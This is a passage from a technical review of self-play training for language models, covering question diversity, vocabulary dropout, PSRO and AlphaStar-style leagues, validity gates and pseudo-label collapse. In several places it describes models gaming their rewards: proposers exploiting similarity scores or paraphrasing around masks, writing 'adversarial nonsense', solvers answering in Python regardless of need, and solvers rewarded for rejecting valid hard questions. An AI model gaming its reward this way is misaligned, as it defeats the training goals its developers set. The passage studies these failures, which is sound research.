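This argument rests entirely on the detector's design. A simple test would be to keep the first round's solver as a fixed reference and score the same questions with it throughout training. If its scores and the detector's drifted apart while the questions became more repetitive, the detector would have drifted with the solver.

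The closest observed problem involves a different signal that also comes from the solver. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards a proposed problem if training on it would change the solver in nearly the same direction as training on a reference problem. In theorem proving, this could reward copies of the seed problem the proposer started from, since training on a copy pushes the solver in the same direction. To counter this, *CompassPlay* multiplies the reward by one minus the similarity to the seed. This shows that a signal from inside the solver can favour repetition, although it isn't a case of representational drift.

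### Running out of questions

A memory that never deletes anything grows every round, but the proposer can write only a limited number of question types. Once the memory holds most of those types, almost every new question has a close match, so the closest-match penalty is about the same for all of them and GRPO cancels it. If a few questions still looked new, they would get a large advantage, whether they were good problems or just strange ones.

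R-Diverse showed no sign of this in five rounds. Li, He and colleagues took 200 questions from each round and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. In each round, the solver that the proposer trained against got between 47.0% and 50.5% of the questions right, so they stayed near the intended difficulty. The untrained base model's score fell from 47.5% on the first round's questions to 39.0% on the fifth's, which suggests that the questions became harder, though more of them may have been flawed or GPT-4o may have made more mistakes. The fifth solver got 50.5% of the fifth round's questions right, compared with 47.0% for the fourth solver, so there was apparently still something to learn. The proposer's entropy also rose, from 0.64 to 0.94.

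Exhaustion therefore remains a possible problem for longer runs, and five rounds are too few to test it. Prism reduces the risk by shrinking its visit counts by 1% with every batch, so a visit loses half its weight after about 69 batches. Regions that were popular early can then become rare again and earn high rewards. This keeps the proposer supplied with worthwhile questions, but it does so by allowing a slow version of the cycling that a memory was supposed to stop.

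The proposer can also avoid running out of new questions by inventing definitions. *R-Diverse* illustrates how questions become more sophisticated with one from a fifth round, which calls a positive integer *n* "super-divisible" if φ(*n*) leaves a prime remainder when divided by any divisor *d* of *n*. (φ(*n*) counts the integers from 1 to *n* that share no factor with *n*.) The task is to find the smallest such number with a further property. But 1 divides every integer, and division by 1 always leaves a remainder of 0, which isn't prime. No super-divisible numbers exist, so the question has no answer, but a memory of earlier problems would probably contain nothing like it.

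## The case for building variety into sampling instead of the reward

Even with a memory and a better similarity measure, the proposer still has a similarity score to exploit. Another approach avoids this by leaving the reward alone and restricting what training samples from, either the opponents a model meets or the words it can use. The idea comes from games, where researchers encountered a problem related to collapse long before anyone tried self-play with language models.

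### Cycling in rock-paper-scissors

An agent that trains only against its own latest version can cycle through the same strategies without improving. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version always beats the previous one, so the agent's training record looks perfect, but the fourth version is the same as the first. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, note that most real-world games are strongly cyclic, and that simple self-play fails to settle on a good strategy in them.

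A good strategy here is one that no opponent can exploit. When one player's gain is the other's loss, this means playing a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose among the three moves at random with equal probability. Exploitability measures how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium. It is the average amount each player could gain by switching to the best reply, so it is 0 at equilibrium. If both players always play rock and a win is worth 1, each could gain 1 by switching to paper, so exploitability is 1.

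*R-Diverse* describes similar cycling in proposers and penalises a proposer for going back to old questions. The usual remedy in games is to keep the old opponents, so that going back to an old strategy no longer wins.

### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, turned this remedy into a general method called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). It keeps every policy it has trained and repeats four steps:

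1. Play the stored policies against each other and record the average results in a table.
2. Use the table to work out how often each stored policy should serve as an opponent.
3. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn with those probabilities.
4. Add the new policy to the store.

If the store holds only rock, the new policy is paper. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium between those two is to play paper every time, and the next new policy is scissors. Plain self-play would produce the same sequence and then return to rock. But once the store holds all three moves, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no new policy can beat that mixture on average, so training stops.

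The second step determines the kind of training. Training against only the latest policy gives plain self-play, and training against all earlier policies equally often gives an older method called fictitious play. Equal weights can waste effort because the best reply may already be in the store. For example, the best reply to an equal mix of rock and paper is paper. With equilibrium weights, a policy that the equilibrium leaves out never appears as an opponent, so new policies may not learn how to play against it.

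Lanctot and colleagues therefore give every stored policy a minimum probability, equal to a constant γ divided by the number of policies. If γ is 0.2 and there are ten policies, each one appears in at least 2% of games. An entropy bonus offers no such minimum, because a larger reward gap always makes the weaker answer rarer. The policy in training can't push an opponent below 2%, because it doesn't choose its opponents. (The minimum does shrink as the store grows, to 0.2% with 100 policies.)

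Variety is a by-product of this process. Yao and colleagues prove that, until the stored policies can be mixed into an equilibrium, at least one player's next best reply will be a policy that no mixture of that player's stored policies could reproduce. In a finite game, PSRO must therefore eventually reach an equilibrium, even without a diversity term. This can take a long time because some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, require every possible strategy.

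### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a war game in which players build armies without seeing the whole map. Plain self-play had worked for backgammon and Go, but *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) reports that it wasn't enough to produce strong StarCraft players. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the game's grandmaster level in 2019, trained in a league of agents with different roles.

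The main agents play against themselves and all the other agents in the league, including past versions. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) explains that the league chooses their opponents by win rate instead of uniformly, so the main agents play more often against opponents that beat them. Main exploiters play only against the main agents, and league exploiters look for weaknesses in the whole league. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) points out that a main agent has to learn a range of strategies, while a main exploiter needs only the ones that defeat the main agent. The league also periodically resets the exploiters to an agent that learned from human games, so that each search for weaknesses starts over.

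An exploiter is rewarded for beating the main agent, not for being different. Attacks that the main agent can already stop no longer win, so the exploiter has to find new ones. Because the rules of the game decide the winner, an exploiter can't be rewarded for exploiting a weakness the main agent doesn't have.

This is good evidence that sampling can sustain variety, but *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the three types of agent greatly increase the computation required. *TStarBot-X* (2020), which describes an open reimplementation, found that giving the exploiters as many training steps as AlphaStar did would make a single training period last more than ten days.

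AlphaStar's variety also came partly from human data. The exploiters were repeatedly reset to a model trained to imitate human play, and the main agents received statistics about human strategies as an input, which *TStarBot-X* lists as another source of variety. A proposer that starts from a base model and receives no data from outside the loop has fewer sources of variety.

### When a more diverse population is no stronger

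To speed up PSRO, several researchers have added diversity terms to the training of new policies, which puts a diversity score back into the reward. Many of these terms compare policies by their average payoffs against each current opponent. A new policy counts as diverse if no mixture of existing policies would produce the same payoffs. Yao and colleagues show that a population can become more diverse by this standard without becoming harder to exploit.

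Their example gives one player in rock-paper-scissors three extra moves. R′, P′ and S′ work like rock, paper and scissors, but each also beats the move it copies. The player's population so far is scissors, R′ and P′. The opponent's population contains rock, paper and an even mix of the two. The player can now add either S′ or an even mix of rock and R′.

| Player's policy | Against rock | Against paper | Against the even mix | Against scissors (not yet in the opponent's population) |
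|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R′ | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| P′ | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Candidate: S′ | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Candidate: half R, half R′ | 0.5 | −1 | −0.25 | 1 |

S′ gets no credit for diversity because it has the same payoffs as S against all the current opponents, while the mix of R and R′ gets credit because its payoffs are new. But S′ is the better choice, because it beats scissors. With S′, the player can play R′, P′ and S′ a third of the time each and win 1/3 on average against any opponent. With the mix, the player can guarantee only 0.2, no more than before.

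The measure fails to detect a useful difference here, much as BLEU fails to detect a repetition. Yao and colleagues also argue that such a term can encourage a player to lose on purpose, since unusual losses produce unusual payoffs, but they don't report an observed case.

Their own measure compares what policies do instead of how they score. Training a new policy maximises

(average payoff against the opponents' mixture) + λ · (distance to the closest mixture of existing policies)

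where λ is the weight on diversity. The distance is the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the situations that arise in play. It is zero if some mixture of the old policies already behaves like the new one.

Yao and colleagues prove that enlarging the set of available mixtures never makes a population more exploitable, and that training with this term can converge only to an equilibrium. But a larger set doesn't always help. In the example above, the mix of R and R′ also enlarges the set but leaves the guaranteed payoff at 0.2.

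In Goofspiel, a card game based on bidding, agents trained with this measure won about 62% of their games against agents from three other versions of PSRO. A diversity score in the reward can therefore be useful, at least when exploitability gives an exact standard for testing it. A set of maths questions has no equilibrium, so the proof doesn't apply to a proposer.

### Vocabulary dropout

*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) applies the sampling approach to R-Zero. The researchers argue that the rules of a game constrain self-play, so a difficult position generally has to be strategically demanding. A question can split the solver's answers for bad reasons, and a proposer can settle on a few templates that reliably split them. The researchers therefore constrain the proposer by removing a random part of its vocabulary before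 every batch.

Each token stays available with probability α (0.75 or 0.85 in the main experiments), independently of the others. The markers around the question and the notation for the final answer always stay available. Every removed token gets a probability of zero, and the probabilities of the remaining tokens scale up so that they sum to one. The mask applies both while the proposer trains and while it writes questions for the solver. The solver always has its full vocabulary.

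A proposer could easily learn to work around a fixed mask. If "divisors" were always missing, it would switch to "factors" and keep using the same template. With a new mask for every batch, no single wording works for long. If the mask keeps each token with 75% probability, a template that depends on ten particular tokens can be used in 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, of batches, and one that depends on twenty can be used in about 0.3%.

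The mask isn't part of the reward, so GRPO's normalisation can't cancel or amplify it, as it can a diversity bonus. Training can't weaken the mask either, no matter how much reward a masked word would have earned.

A simpler way to vary the questions is to raise the sampling temperature, which makes token probabilities more even. This failed immediately at temperatures of 1.5 or above, because the proposer couldn't fill a batch with valid questions and answers.

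### More varied questions

Dineen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base for five rounds and repeated each setting three times. Unlike the original R-Zero, their loop trains the solver to match the proposer's stated answer instead of a majority vote.

Without the mask, most of the narrowing happened between the first and second rounds, even with R-Zero's repetition penalty in place. The 75% mask produced more variety on three kinds of measure:

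- In wording, the average BLEU overlap between questions was roughly half as large.
- In meaning, the researchers used the Vendi score, which estimates from embeddings how many distinct types of question a set contains. For all five rounds combined, it was 70.2 with the mask and 52.1 without it on the smaller model, and 57.2 and 42.2 on the larger one.
- In function, they trained a fresh copy of the base model to predict the text of the questions and measured how much its predictions improved. This quantity, called epiplexity, was about 35% higher with the mask, which suggests that the questions contained more to learn.

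On the smaller model, the mask's lead in the Vendi score grew only from 16.9 in the first round to 18.1, so the mask mostly raised the level of variety there and did little to change its trend. On the larger model, the lead grew from 11.1 to 15.0.

Most of this variety comes from the mask, not from a change in the proposer. On the larger model, the combined Vendi score was 46.1 when the mask applied only during training, not far above the 42.2 without a mask. When the mask applied only while the proposer wrote the solver's questions, the score was 55.5. A proposer trained with the mask still writes a fairly narrow range of questions without it.

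This suits an approach that builds variety into sampling, but it means the mask probably has to stay on. In another run on the larger model, the share of available tokens rose gradually from 75% to 100%. The solver's maths average peaked in the third round, compared with the fifth when the share stayed at 75%. Dineen and colleagues favour the gradual version, which scored higher in three of the five rounds and fluctuated less. But its earlier peak could also mean that the decline returns as the mask is phased out, much as entropy fell again when Jia and colleagues removed their bonuses.

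### Solver accuracy

The table shows the solver's average accuracy on six maths benchmarks. All the trained models are from the fifth round, so the results don't depend on choosing the best round afterwards. KL-Cov and Clip-Cov are existing methods that restrain updates on the tokens most responsible for falling entropy.

| Setting | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.1 | 38.9 |
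| Full vocabulary | 38.3 | 39.4 |
| 85% of tokens available | 39.3 | 41.1 |
| 75% of tokens available | 36.5 | 43.8 |
| KL-Cov | 37.0 | 41.6 |
| Clip-Cov | 38.7 | 41.5 |

On the larger model, the 75% mask scored 4.4 points higher than the full vocabulary. More than four fifths of that gain came from AMC and the two AIME tests, which have only 100 problems combined. The improvement on OlympiadBench, from 23.1% to 27.7%, is more reliable because that benchmark has 910 problems. Accuracy rose by 1.7 points on GSM8K and fell by 1.8 points on MATH500, another set of competition problems.

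The smaller model's results weaken the idea that variety was responsible. With the 75% mask, its questions were more varied on every measure, but its solver did worse than with the full vocabulary. With the 85% mask, the solver gained one point.

The number of questions with correct answers fits these results better. Dineen and colleagues checked the proposer's answers by having GPT-4.1-mini solve the fifth-round questions that passed the difficulty gate. With the larger model, the proposer's answer was correct for 325 questions with the 75% mask and 163 without it. With the smaller model, it was correct for 269 with the mask and 275 without it. The larger model's solver may have improved because it had about twice as many questions with correct answers, whether or not those questions were more varied.

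A further experiment came closer to testing the questions on their own. GPT-5-mini checked the answers to the fifth-round questions from the larger model's runs, and the researchers trained a new Qwen3-4B-Base only on questions whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed. The new model averaged 41.3% with questions written under the mask and 38.2% with the ordinary ones. A difference in wrong labels therefore can't be the main cause of the gap, but a difference in the number of questions could be, because the researchers trained on however many passed the check.

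They also tried a light mask, which left 95% of tokens available, while training a single model on GSM8K with ordinary GRPO. At the end of training, the model's entropy was 3.8 times as high as without the mask, but the model was no more accurate overall. It did better on four of seven benchmarks but dropped from 70.6% to 63.0% on MATH500.

### Writing around the mask

A proposer can't use a missing word, but it can often express the same idea in other words. With a 75% mask, "divisors" and "factors" are both missing in only one batch out of 16. In the other 15, the proposer can still generate a problem about how many numbers divide 360, and the solver gets the same exercise. The mask guarantees varied wording but only makes varied mathematics more likely.

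Dineen and colleagues give a pair of fifth-round questions that shows both effects. In each, Sarah is baking cookies. The ordinary proposer's question is how many batches she needs if five trays hold 12 cookies each and she wants 60. In the masked proposer's question, half of her 120 items are sugar cookies, four fifths of the rest are oat cakes, and the task is to find how many granola bars are left. The second question needs more steps, but it still involves Sarah and cookies. The researchers chose pairs with a shared theme, so this example doesn't show how often themes persist under masking.

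The reported figures don't show how much of the variety is paraphrase. Masked proposers used 36% to 52% more distinct tokens, but either new exercises or synonyms could produce that increase. The Vendi score depends on embeddings, which reflect wording as well as meaning. A more direct test would group the questions by mathematical structure, as *Questioning the Questions* did for R-Zero. If a few structures still dominated, the proposer would be rewording the same kinds of exercises to get around the mask.

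The mask can also damage good questions, because it removes words regardless of their purpose. A new kind of geometry question that needs the word "tangent" loses it in a quarter of all batches, just as a stale question loses "cookies". The proposer must then use a substitute, and it may not have a good one. If it gives "divisors" a probability of 80%, "factors" 19% and various unsuitable words 1%, removing "divisors" raises the unsuitable words to 5%, and removing "factors" as well leaves only the unsuitable words.

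This may be why the smaller model performed badly under the stronger mask. In the fifth round, its count of valid questions fell from 6,771 without the mask to 3,377 with it, while the larger model's fell from 7,044 to 4,864. Dineen and colleagues suggest that a larger model can express the same thing in more ways, so it can work around missing words and stay coherent. If so, the ability that lets it keep writing good questions under the mask also makes it easier for it to paraphrase stale ones.

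Even on the larger model, the mask made the proposer's stated answers less reliable. In the first round, GPT-4.1-mini agreed with 61.8% of them with the mask and 81.4% without it. By the fifth round, agreement had fallen to 32.4% with the mask and 38.0% without it.

### Leaving the proposer untrained

If training narrows the proposer, another option is not to train it. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, tried this with Absolute Zero on a three-billion-parameter coding model, keeping only the updates for the solver's role. Entropy still fell, but stayed higher than in the standard version.

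Chae and colleagues suggest that training both roles doubles the pressure on the model. This explanation is reasonable, and it means the entropy may have stayed higher only because the model had changed less. In Absolute Zero, one model plays both roles, so the "frozen" proposer also kept changing as the solver learned. Entropy here measures how spread out the model's token choices are, so a proposer can have high entropy while writing many versions of one exercise.

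In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on accuracy. Their proposer gets a short prompt naming a topic, such as three-digit arithmetic, and the solver learns from majority votes or, for programming, from tests the proposer writes. They varied how often they trained the proposer.

| Proposer training | Multiplication | Linear equations | Programming |
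|---|---|---|---|
| No self-play | 79.1% | 44.0% | 32.0% |
| Never | 93.4% | 56.3% | 34.3% |
| Every 5 steps | 94.8% | 60.0% | 39.1% |

Self-play without proposer training achieved about nine tenths of the improvement on multiplication and three quarters on linear equations, but only a third on programming. A proposer without training of its own may be enough for a narrow topic, where the difficulty doesn't have to change much. These figures are based on each run's best score within 100 steps, so they don't show whether leaving out proposer training would delay a decline.

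The same researchers compared writing questions during training with writing them all beforehand. To write them beforehand, they asked the model 400 times for 16 arithmetic problems with a range of difficulties, which gave 6,400 questions. These were visibly less varied than the questions written during training, and the solver learned less from them.

Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues attribute the difference to the proposer's training, which adapts the questions to what the solver can do. But the proposer also wrote questions one at a time during training, whereas it wrote the earlier ones 16 at a time, and a model that writes a list may copy its own earlier entries. The multiplication result in the table makes this second explanation plausible, because a proposer that wrote questions during training but was not itself updated came within 1.4 points of the trained one. Asking for the 6,400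 questions one at a time would show how much of the lost variety came from writing them in lists.

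## The case that valid questions matter more than varied ones

A question with no answer can be as original as a good one. Similarity measures, memories and vocabulary masks all push a proposer towards varied questions, but none checks whether the questions make sense. Some researchers consider this check more important. They think self-play fails mainly because the solver trains on ill-posed questions and wrong pseudo-labels, and a diversity signal can't fix either. The vocabulary dropout experiments offer tentative support for this view, since the solver's accuracy followed the number of correctly answered questions more closely than their variety.

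### Repairing the invalid questions

Li and colleagues found in *Questioning the Questions* that the share of R-Zero's questions that were valid fell from 76.5% to 39.5% in five rounds. The agreement gate made this worse, as only 27.64% of the questions that passed it in the fifth round were valid. An invalid question was therefore about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one, probably because the solver keeps giving different answers to ambiguous questions after it has mastered the valid ones.

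More than half of 1,317 invalid questions from R-Zero's training data had no possible answer. Contradictions accounted for 28.9% of the invalid questions, and 27.5% had no solution, like R-Diverse's question about "super-divisible" numbers. Another 23.9% were ambiguous, and 13.7% left out necessary information.

To test whether invalid questions do harm, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two versions of a dataset. Both contained the same 766 valid questions. The original also contained 507 invalid questions, which GPT-5.6 Sol repaired for the other version, keeping their topic and changing their difficulty as little as possible. The two runs were similar at first and then diverged. The solver's maths average was 46.17 before training, and it finished at 49.91 when trained on the repaired dataset and 46.54 when trained on the original. Training on the original, in which two fifths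 of the questions were invalid, therefore raised the average by only 0.37 points.

This is the most direct evidence for the view, because the repairs made the questions valid without changing their topics. But repairing an unanswerable question also makes a correct label possible, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of valid questions from the effect of correct labels. It also doesn't show whether invalid questions harm the model or only waste training time. A third run on only the 766 valid questions would settle that.

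### Seven runs with and without a gate

*Survive or Collapse* makes the broader claim that a filter on the training data, not the design of the reward, keeps self-play stable. The researchers used a loop like Absolute Zero's, in which Qwen3-4B-Base writes a Python program with an input and then, as the solver, predicts the output. Their execution gate runs each program twice and admits it to the training data only if it finishes without an error and gives the same output both times. With the gate off, everything the software can parse is admitted.

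They combined the gate with two kinds of reward. A grounded solver earns a reward when its answer matches the program's real output. An intrinsic solver answers each task 16 times, and each answer's reward is the share of the 16 that agree with it, whether or not it is right. The proposer's reward is one minus the solver's success rate. For a grounded proposer, success means matching the real output, and for an intrinsic one, it means matching the output the proposer predicted.

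The table shows the seven combinations they ran. The last column comes from a second experiment with a much simpler programming language.

| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Gate | Python accuracy | Simple-language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | about 0.14 | about 0.53 |
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
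| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Intrinsic | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Accuracy on Python rose to between 0.67 and 0.71 with the gate, even when neither reward used the real output. Without the gate, it fell below 0.01, far worse than before training, even when both rewards used the real output.

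None of the seven runs included a diversity reward, so the gated runs show that a loop can avoid collapse without one, at least for the few hundred steps they lasted. The solver trained on a mixture of new and old tasks, which may have helped in the same way as replay does in R-Diverse. The experiments didn't test whether a diversity reward would prevent collapse without the gate. It is hard to see how one would help, though, since programs with unpredictable outputs can be as varied as any others.

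Such programs are why even the grounded solvers failed on Python. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on side effects, on how Python displays decimals, or on an internal ordering that changes from run to run. Solvers can't predict these outputs by reasoning, so they could learn little from the reward. This makes the comparison a somewhat unfair test of the rewards, because a reward based on the true output can't work when there is no single true output.

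The simpler language removes this problem. It has 15 operators and two integer variables, and every accepted expression gives exactly one integer. Without the gate, the two intrinsic solvers still fell below the baseline, but the grounded solvers ended at 0.50 and 0.58, close to where they started. The researchers argue that the language itself replaces the gate. That is reasonable, but it means a reward based on true answers can prevent collapse without a filter if the questions can't be ambiguous. Even with the gate, scores in this language improved by only 7 to 10 points on a test of 150 problems, where chance alone can move a score by 4 points or more.

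### How a solver learns to agree on a wrong answer

The intrinsic solvers failed in a different way. Suppose that 9 of a solver's 16 answers are the same wrong number, 5 are right, and the other 2 are two different mistakes. The nine each earn a reward of 9/16, the right answers 5/16, and the last two 1/16. After GRPO's normalisation, the advantages are about +0.80, −0.62 and −2.04, so training makes the right answer less likely. Once all 16 answers agree, every advantage is zero, so training does not correct the mistake.

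*Survive or Collapse* measures this as the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy. Without the gate, the gap reached about 1 within roughly 200 steps, meaning the solver agreed with itself almost perfectly and was almost always wrong. With the gate on and both rewards intrinsic, the gap stayed small.

The gate doesn't give the solver any answers, so it must help by changing which tasks the solver sees. A plausible explanation is that correct reasoning about a well-behaved program leads to one output while mistakes lead to many different ones, so the most common answer tends to be right. When a program has no stable output, no answer has this advantage, and whichever one is most common early on can become dominant.

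Surprisingly, with the gate off and an intrinsic solver, the solver reached its wrong consensus in fewer steps when the proposer was grounded, meaning that its reward used true outputs. The researchers suggest that a grounded proposer writes cleaner programs, on which the solver's answers converge faster. This is hard to reconcile with their other observation that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous programs.

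The reward formula suggests another explanation. If the solver always gives the same wrong output for a task, its true success rate is zero, so a grounded proposer gets the maximum reward for writing that task. Because one model plays both roles, an intrinsic proposer may well have predicted the same wrong output, in which case it gets no reward. The experiments don't test either explanation. The effect also may not be general, since it comes from comparing one pair of runs, and in the simpler language the run with the grounded proposer ended with higher accuracy.

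### Letting some bad programs through

A real validity filter will make mistakes, so the researchers also tested a leaky gate. The leak rate is the probability that the gate admits a program that failed the check. They tried seven rates from 0 to 1, with intrinsic rewards for both roles.

At a leak rate of 0.05, the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on new tasks of the same kind hardly changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. It was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 0.20 but fell to 0.004 at 0.40. The average over a broader mix of tasks did not reflect this collapse. It was 0.329 at a leak rate of 0.40, slightly above its value before training, and fell below that value only at a leak rate of 0.70.

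The share of bad programs in the training data depends on both the leak rate and how often the proposer's programs fail the check. At a leak rate of 0.05, about 2% of the admitted programs are bad if 30% of the proposer's programs fail, and about 17% are bad if 80% fail. At a leak rate of 0.40, those shares rise to about 15% and 62%. The sweep therefore doesn't show how many invalid questions a loop can tolerate, especially as the proposer's failure rate can change during training.

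In another run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then leaked at a rate of 0.05. Accuracy stayed close to the strict run's until step 400, then dropped to 0.481 by step 500, compared with 0.686 for the strict run. This is odd, because a gate that leaked at the same rate from the beginning did almost no harm. Either a leak is more damaging when it starts later, or runs with the same settings can end very differently. If runs do vary that much, the exact thresholds in the sweep are uncertain too. No leak rate beat the strict gate, although very few of the proposer's programs were still usable late in the strict run.

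### What running the code can't check

An executor can show what a program does, but not whether the program correctly answers the question. This matters whenever the question is written in words. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base to misread "at most *n*" as "fewer than *n*". As the proposer, the model then wrote a short question about a list of numbers and a program to compute the answer. As the solver, it received the question and the list but not the program.

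In the first round of one run, the program's output matched the misreading on all 431 questions that the researchers could check. The programs ran without errors, so an execution gate would not reject them. After three rounds of training on these outputs, at most 3% of the solver's responses were right on questions where the misreading and the correct reading give different answers. When a copy of the model without the misreading wrote the programs instead, the share was between 23% and 58%.

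Correct labels were not always enough, because a second filter could remove the correctly labeled questions. Chauhan and colleagues also taught the model to count from zero, so that it gave the fourth smallest number when a question asked for the third. It made this mistake in at least 99% of its responses. In one round, the unaltered copy correctly answered 395 of 428 such questions, but almost none were used for training, which was limited to questions that the solver got right between one and seven times out of eight. The mistake barely changed over six rounds in one run, though in another it began to clear up after a slow start. R-Zero's agreement gate has a similar weakness, since it discards questions on which the solver is nearly unanimous, even when the solver is wrong.

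### Teaching the solver to reject questions

Most maths questions don't come with a program to run, so a loop like R-Zero needs another way to recognise invalid ones. R-Quest, a method by Li and colleagues, trains the solver to do this. GPT-5.6 Sol first labelled 2,240 questions from R-Zero's training data as valid or invalid and added reference answers for the valid ones. The solver trains on most of these before self-play starts. Its reward is 1 for answering a valid question correctly or answering "INVALID" to an invalid one, −0.5 for rejecting a valid question, and 0 otherwise.

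This reward gives the solver an incentive to reject some questions that are valid but hard, although its prompt forbids this. When the solver has no chance of finding the answer, attempting the question earns nothing, while rejecting it earns a positive reward on average if the question is less than two thirds likely to be valid. By the tenth round, the solver rejected 86.36% of the invalid questions in a held-out set of 297. Its accuracies on the valid and invalid questions averaged 72.93%, which implies that it accepted only about 60% of the valid ones, though the loop apparently works despite losing so many.

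During self-play, the solver first checks each new question nine times. If more than half of the responses are "INVALID", the question fails the validity gate, and the proposer's reward is one half minus the share of "INVALID" responses. Otherwise, the solver attempts the question ten times. If the question also passes a novelty gate, the proposer earns min(*s*, 1 − *s*), with *s* defined as in R-Zero. If it doesn't, the proposer earns 0.

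The question about a rectangle with perimeter 20, which could earn the largest possible difficulty reward in R-Zero, would earn −0.28 if seven of the nine responses rejected it. If only four did, it could still earn the full 0.5. The scheme also scores an invalid question lower than a repeated one, which earns 0.

The novelty gate is the one described earlier: a question fails if a frozen copy of the base model matches it to any of *K* others from its batch. If a fraction *p* of the batch is the same exercise, the chance of passing is about

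(1 − *p*)ᴷ

With *K* = 8, a question passes 43% of the time if it matches 10% of the batch, and 6% of the time if it matches 30%. A common exercise with a difficulty reward of 0.5 and a 30% share of the batch earns 0.03 on average, while a rare one with a difficulty reward of 0.2 and a 1% share earns 0.18. The rare exercise earns more even though it is much further from the ideal difficulty.

The gate can easily become too strict. With *K* = 16, an exercise with a 5% share passes 44% of the time instead of 66%, and one with a 20% share passes 2.8% of the time instead of 16.8%. This setting made the questions less repetitive but lowered maths accuracy in every round.

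### Ten rounds without one gate or the other

Li and colleagues ran R-Quest on Qwen3-4B-Base for ten rounds, along with versions that lacked one or both gates. The untrained model's maths average was 46.17.

| Version | Best average in the first five rounds | What happened over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Both gates | 51.64 | Highest in the tenth round, at 51.92 |
| No novelty gate | 51.02 | A mild decline that stayed above the untrained model |
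| No validity gate | 50.27 | A collapse late in the run |
| Neither (R-Zero) | 49.10 | Fell to 34.60 by the tenth round |

The evidence for putting validity first comes mainly from after the fifth round. At that point, removing either gate had lowered performance by less than 1.5 points. In later rounds, the novelty gate alone delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. The validity gate alone kept the model above its starting point for all ten rounds, but performance still declined, which suggests that the model needed the novelty gate as well.

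GPT-5.6 Sol's labelled questions made up 10% of the solver's training data in every round, so correct answers from a much stronger model kept entering the loop. These answers may have helped to stabilise the solver independently of the gate, so the results don't show that the loop can stay stable without outside help. Running R-Zero with the same labelled questions but no gates would show how much the answers helped.

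Continuing to train the validity judge also seems to matter. When Li and colleagues kept the novelty gate but froze the model that judged validity, the best maths average was 49.93, slightly lower than with no validity gate, although the scores on code and general reasoning were higher. The frozen judge may have been too inaccurate, or the proposer may have learned which flaws the judge missed.

The share of R-Quest's questions that GPT-5.6 Sol judged valid rose from 88.0% in the first round to at least 94.5% from the fourth round on. The solver learned what counts as valid from the same model's labels, so this figure partly measures how well the proposer's questions match one model's judgement. The benchmark scores don't have this weakness, but the ten-round scores cover only one model. Over five rounds, R-Quest also beat R-Zero on OctoThinker-3B, a model from the Llama family, by 30.69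 to 28.25.

A validity check can also work without labels from a stronger model. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a question with an answer, then solves the question again without seeing its first answer. It also rewords the question and solves the new version. The question stays in the training data only if all three answers match. This should catch many questions that have two readings. It would miss the rectangle question if the model assumed a square every time, because the answers would match despite depending on an unstated assumption.

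### A quality score for open-ended requests

Responses to requests such as "explain this to a child" can't be checked by majority vote or by running a program. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) have one model play both proposer and solver on such requests. A reward model scores the solver's responses, and the proposer earns more when those scores are low. The proposer can therefore increase its reward by writing either difficult requests or nonsense.

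A KL penalty discourages nonsense, but Kuba and colleagues report that some runs still eventually turned into "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver often learned to answer most requests in Python, whether or not code was useful. They therefore added a quality score to both roles' rewards. A frozen copy of the original model awards up to seven points, including one if the user's task is identifiable, one if the instruction is clear and specific, and several for the usefulness of the response.

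They write that training with this score could continue "effectively, indefinitely", but they don't show a long training curve to support this. Their comparisons of finished models show more modest results. When they started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the model trained with self-play won 40.6% of comparisons against the original with the quality score and 40.1% without it, which is practically the same. The difference was larger when they started from a model already trained on Alpaca, an existing set of requests. That model won 40.9% of comparisons before self-play, 43.1% after self-play with the quality score, and 40.0% after self-play without it.

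The score also seems to have reduced variety. Performance fell on a set of typical chatbot requests, and Kuba and colleagues suspect that their method favours structured requests. They name more diverse requests as an important goal for future work. Since the score also rewards good responses, the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from clearer requests.

### When wrong labels do little harm

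Invalid questions can't be the only cause of collapse. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that training on majority votes can help at first and then collapse as the model learns to exploit its own pseudo-labels, which can happen without a proposer. The late rounds of R-Zero also suggest this. GPT-5.6 Sol judged 49.0% of R-Zero's questions valid in the tenth round, more than in the fifth. But among the valid questions with a verified answer, the solver's majority answer was right for only 2.06%, compared with 54.69% for R-Quest.

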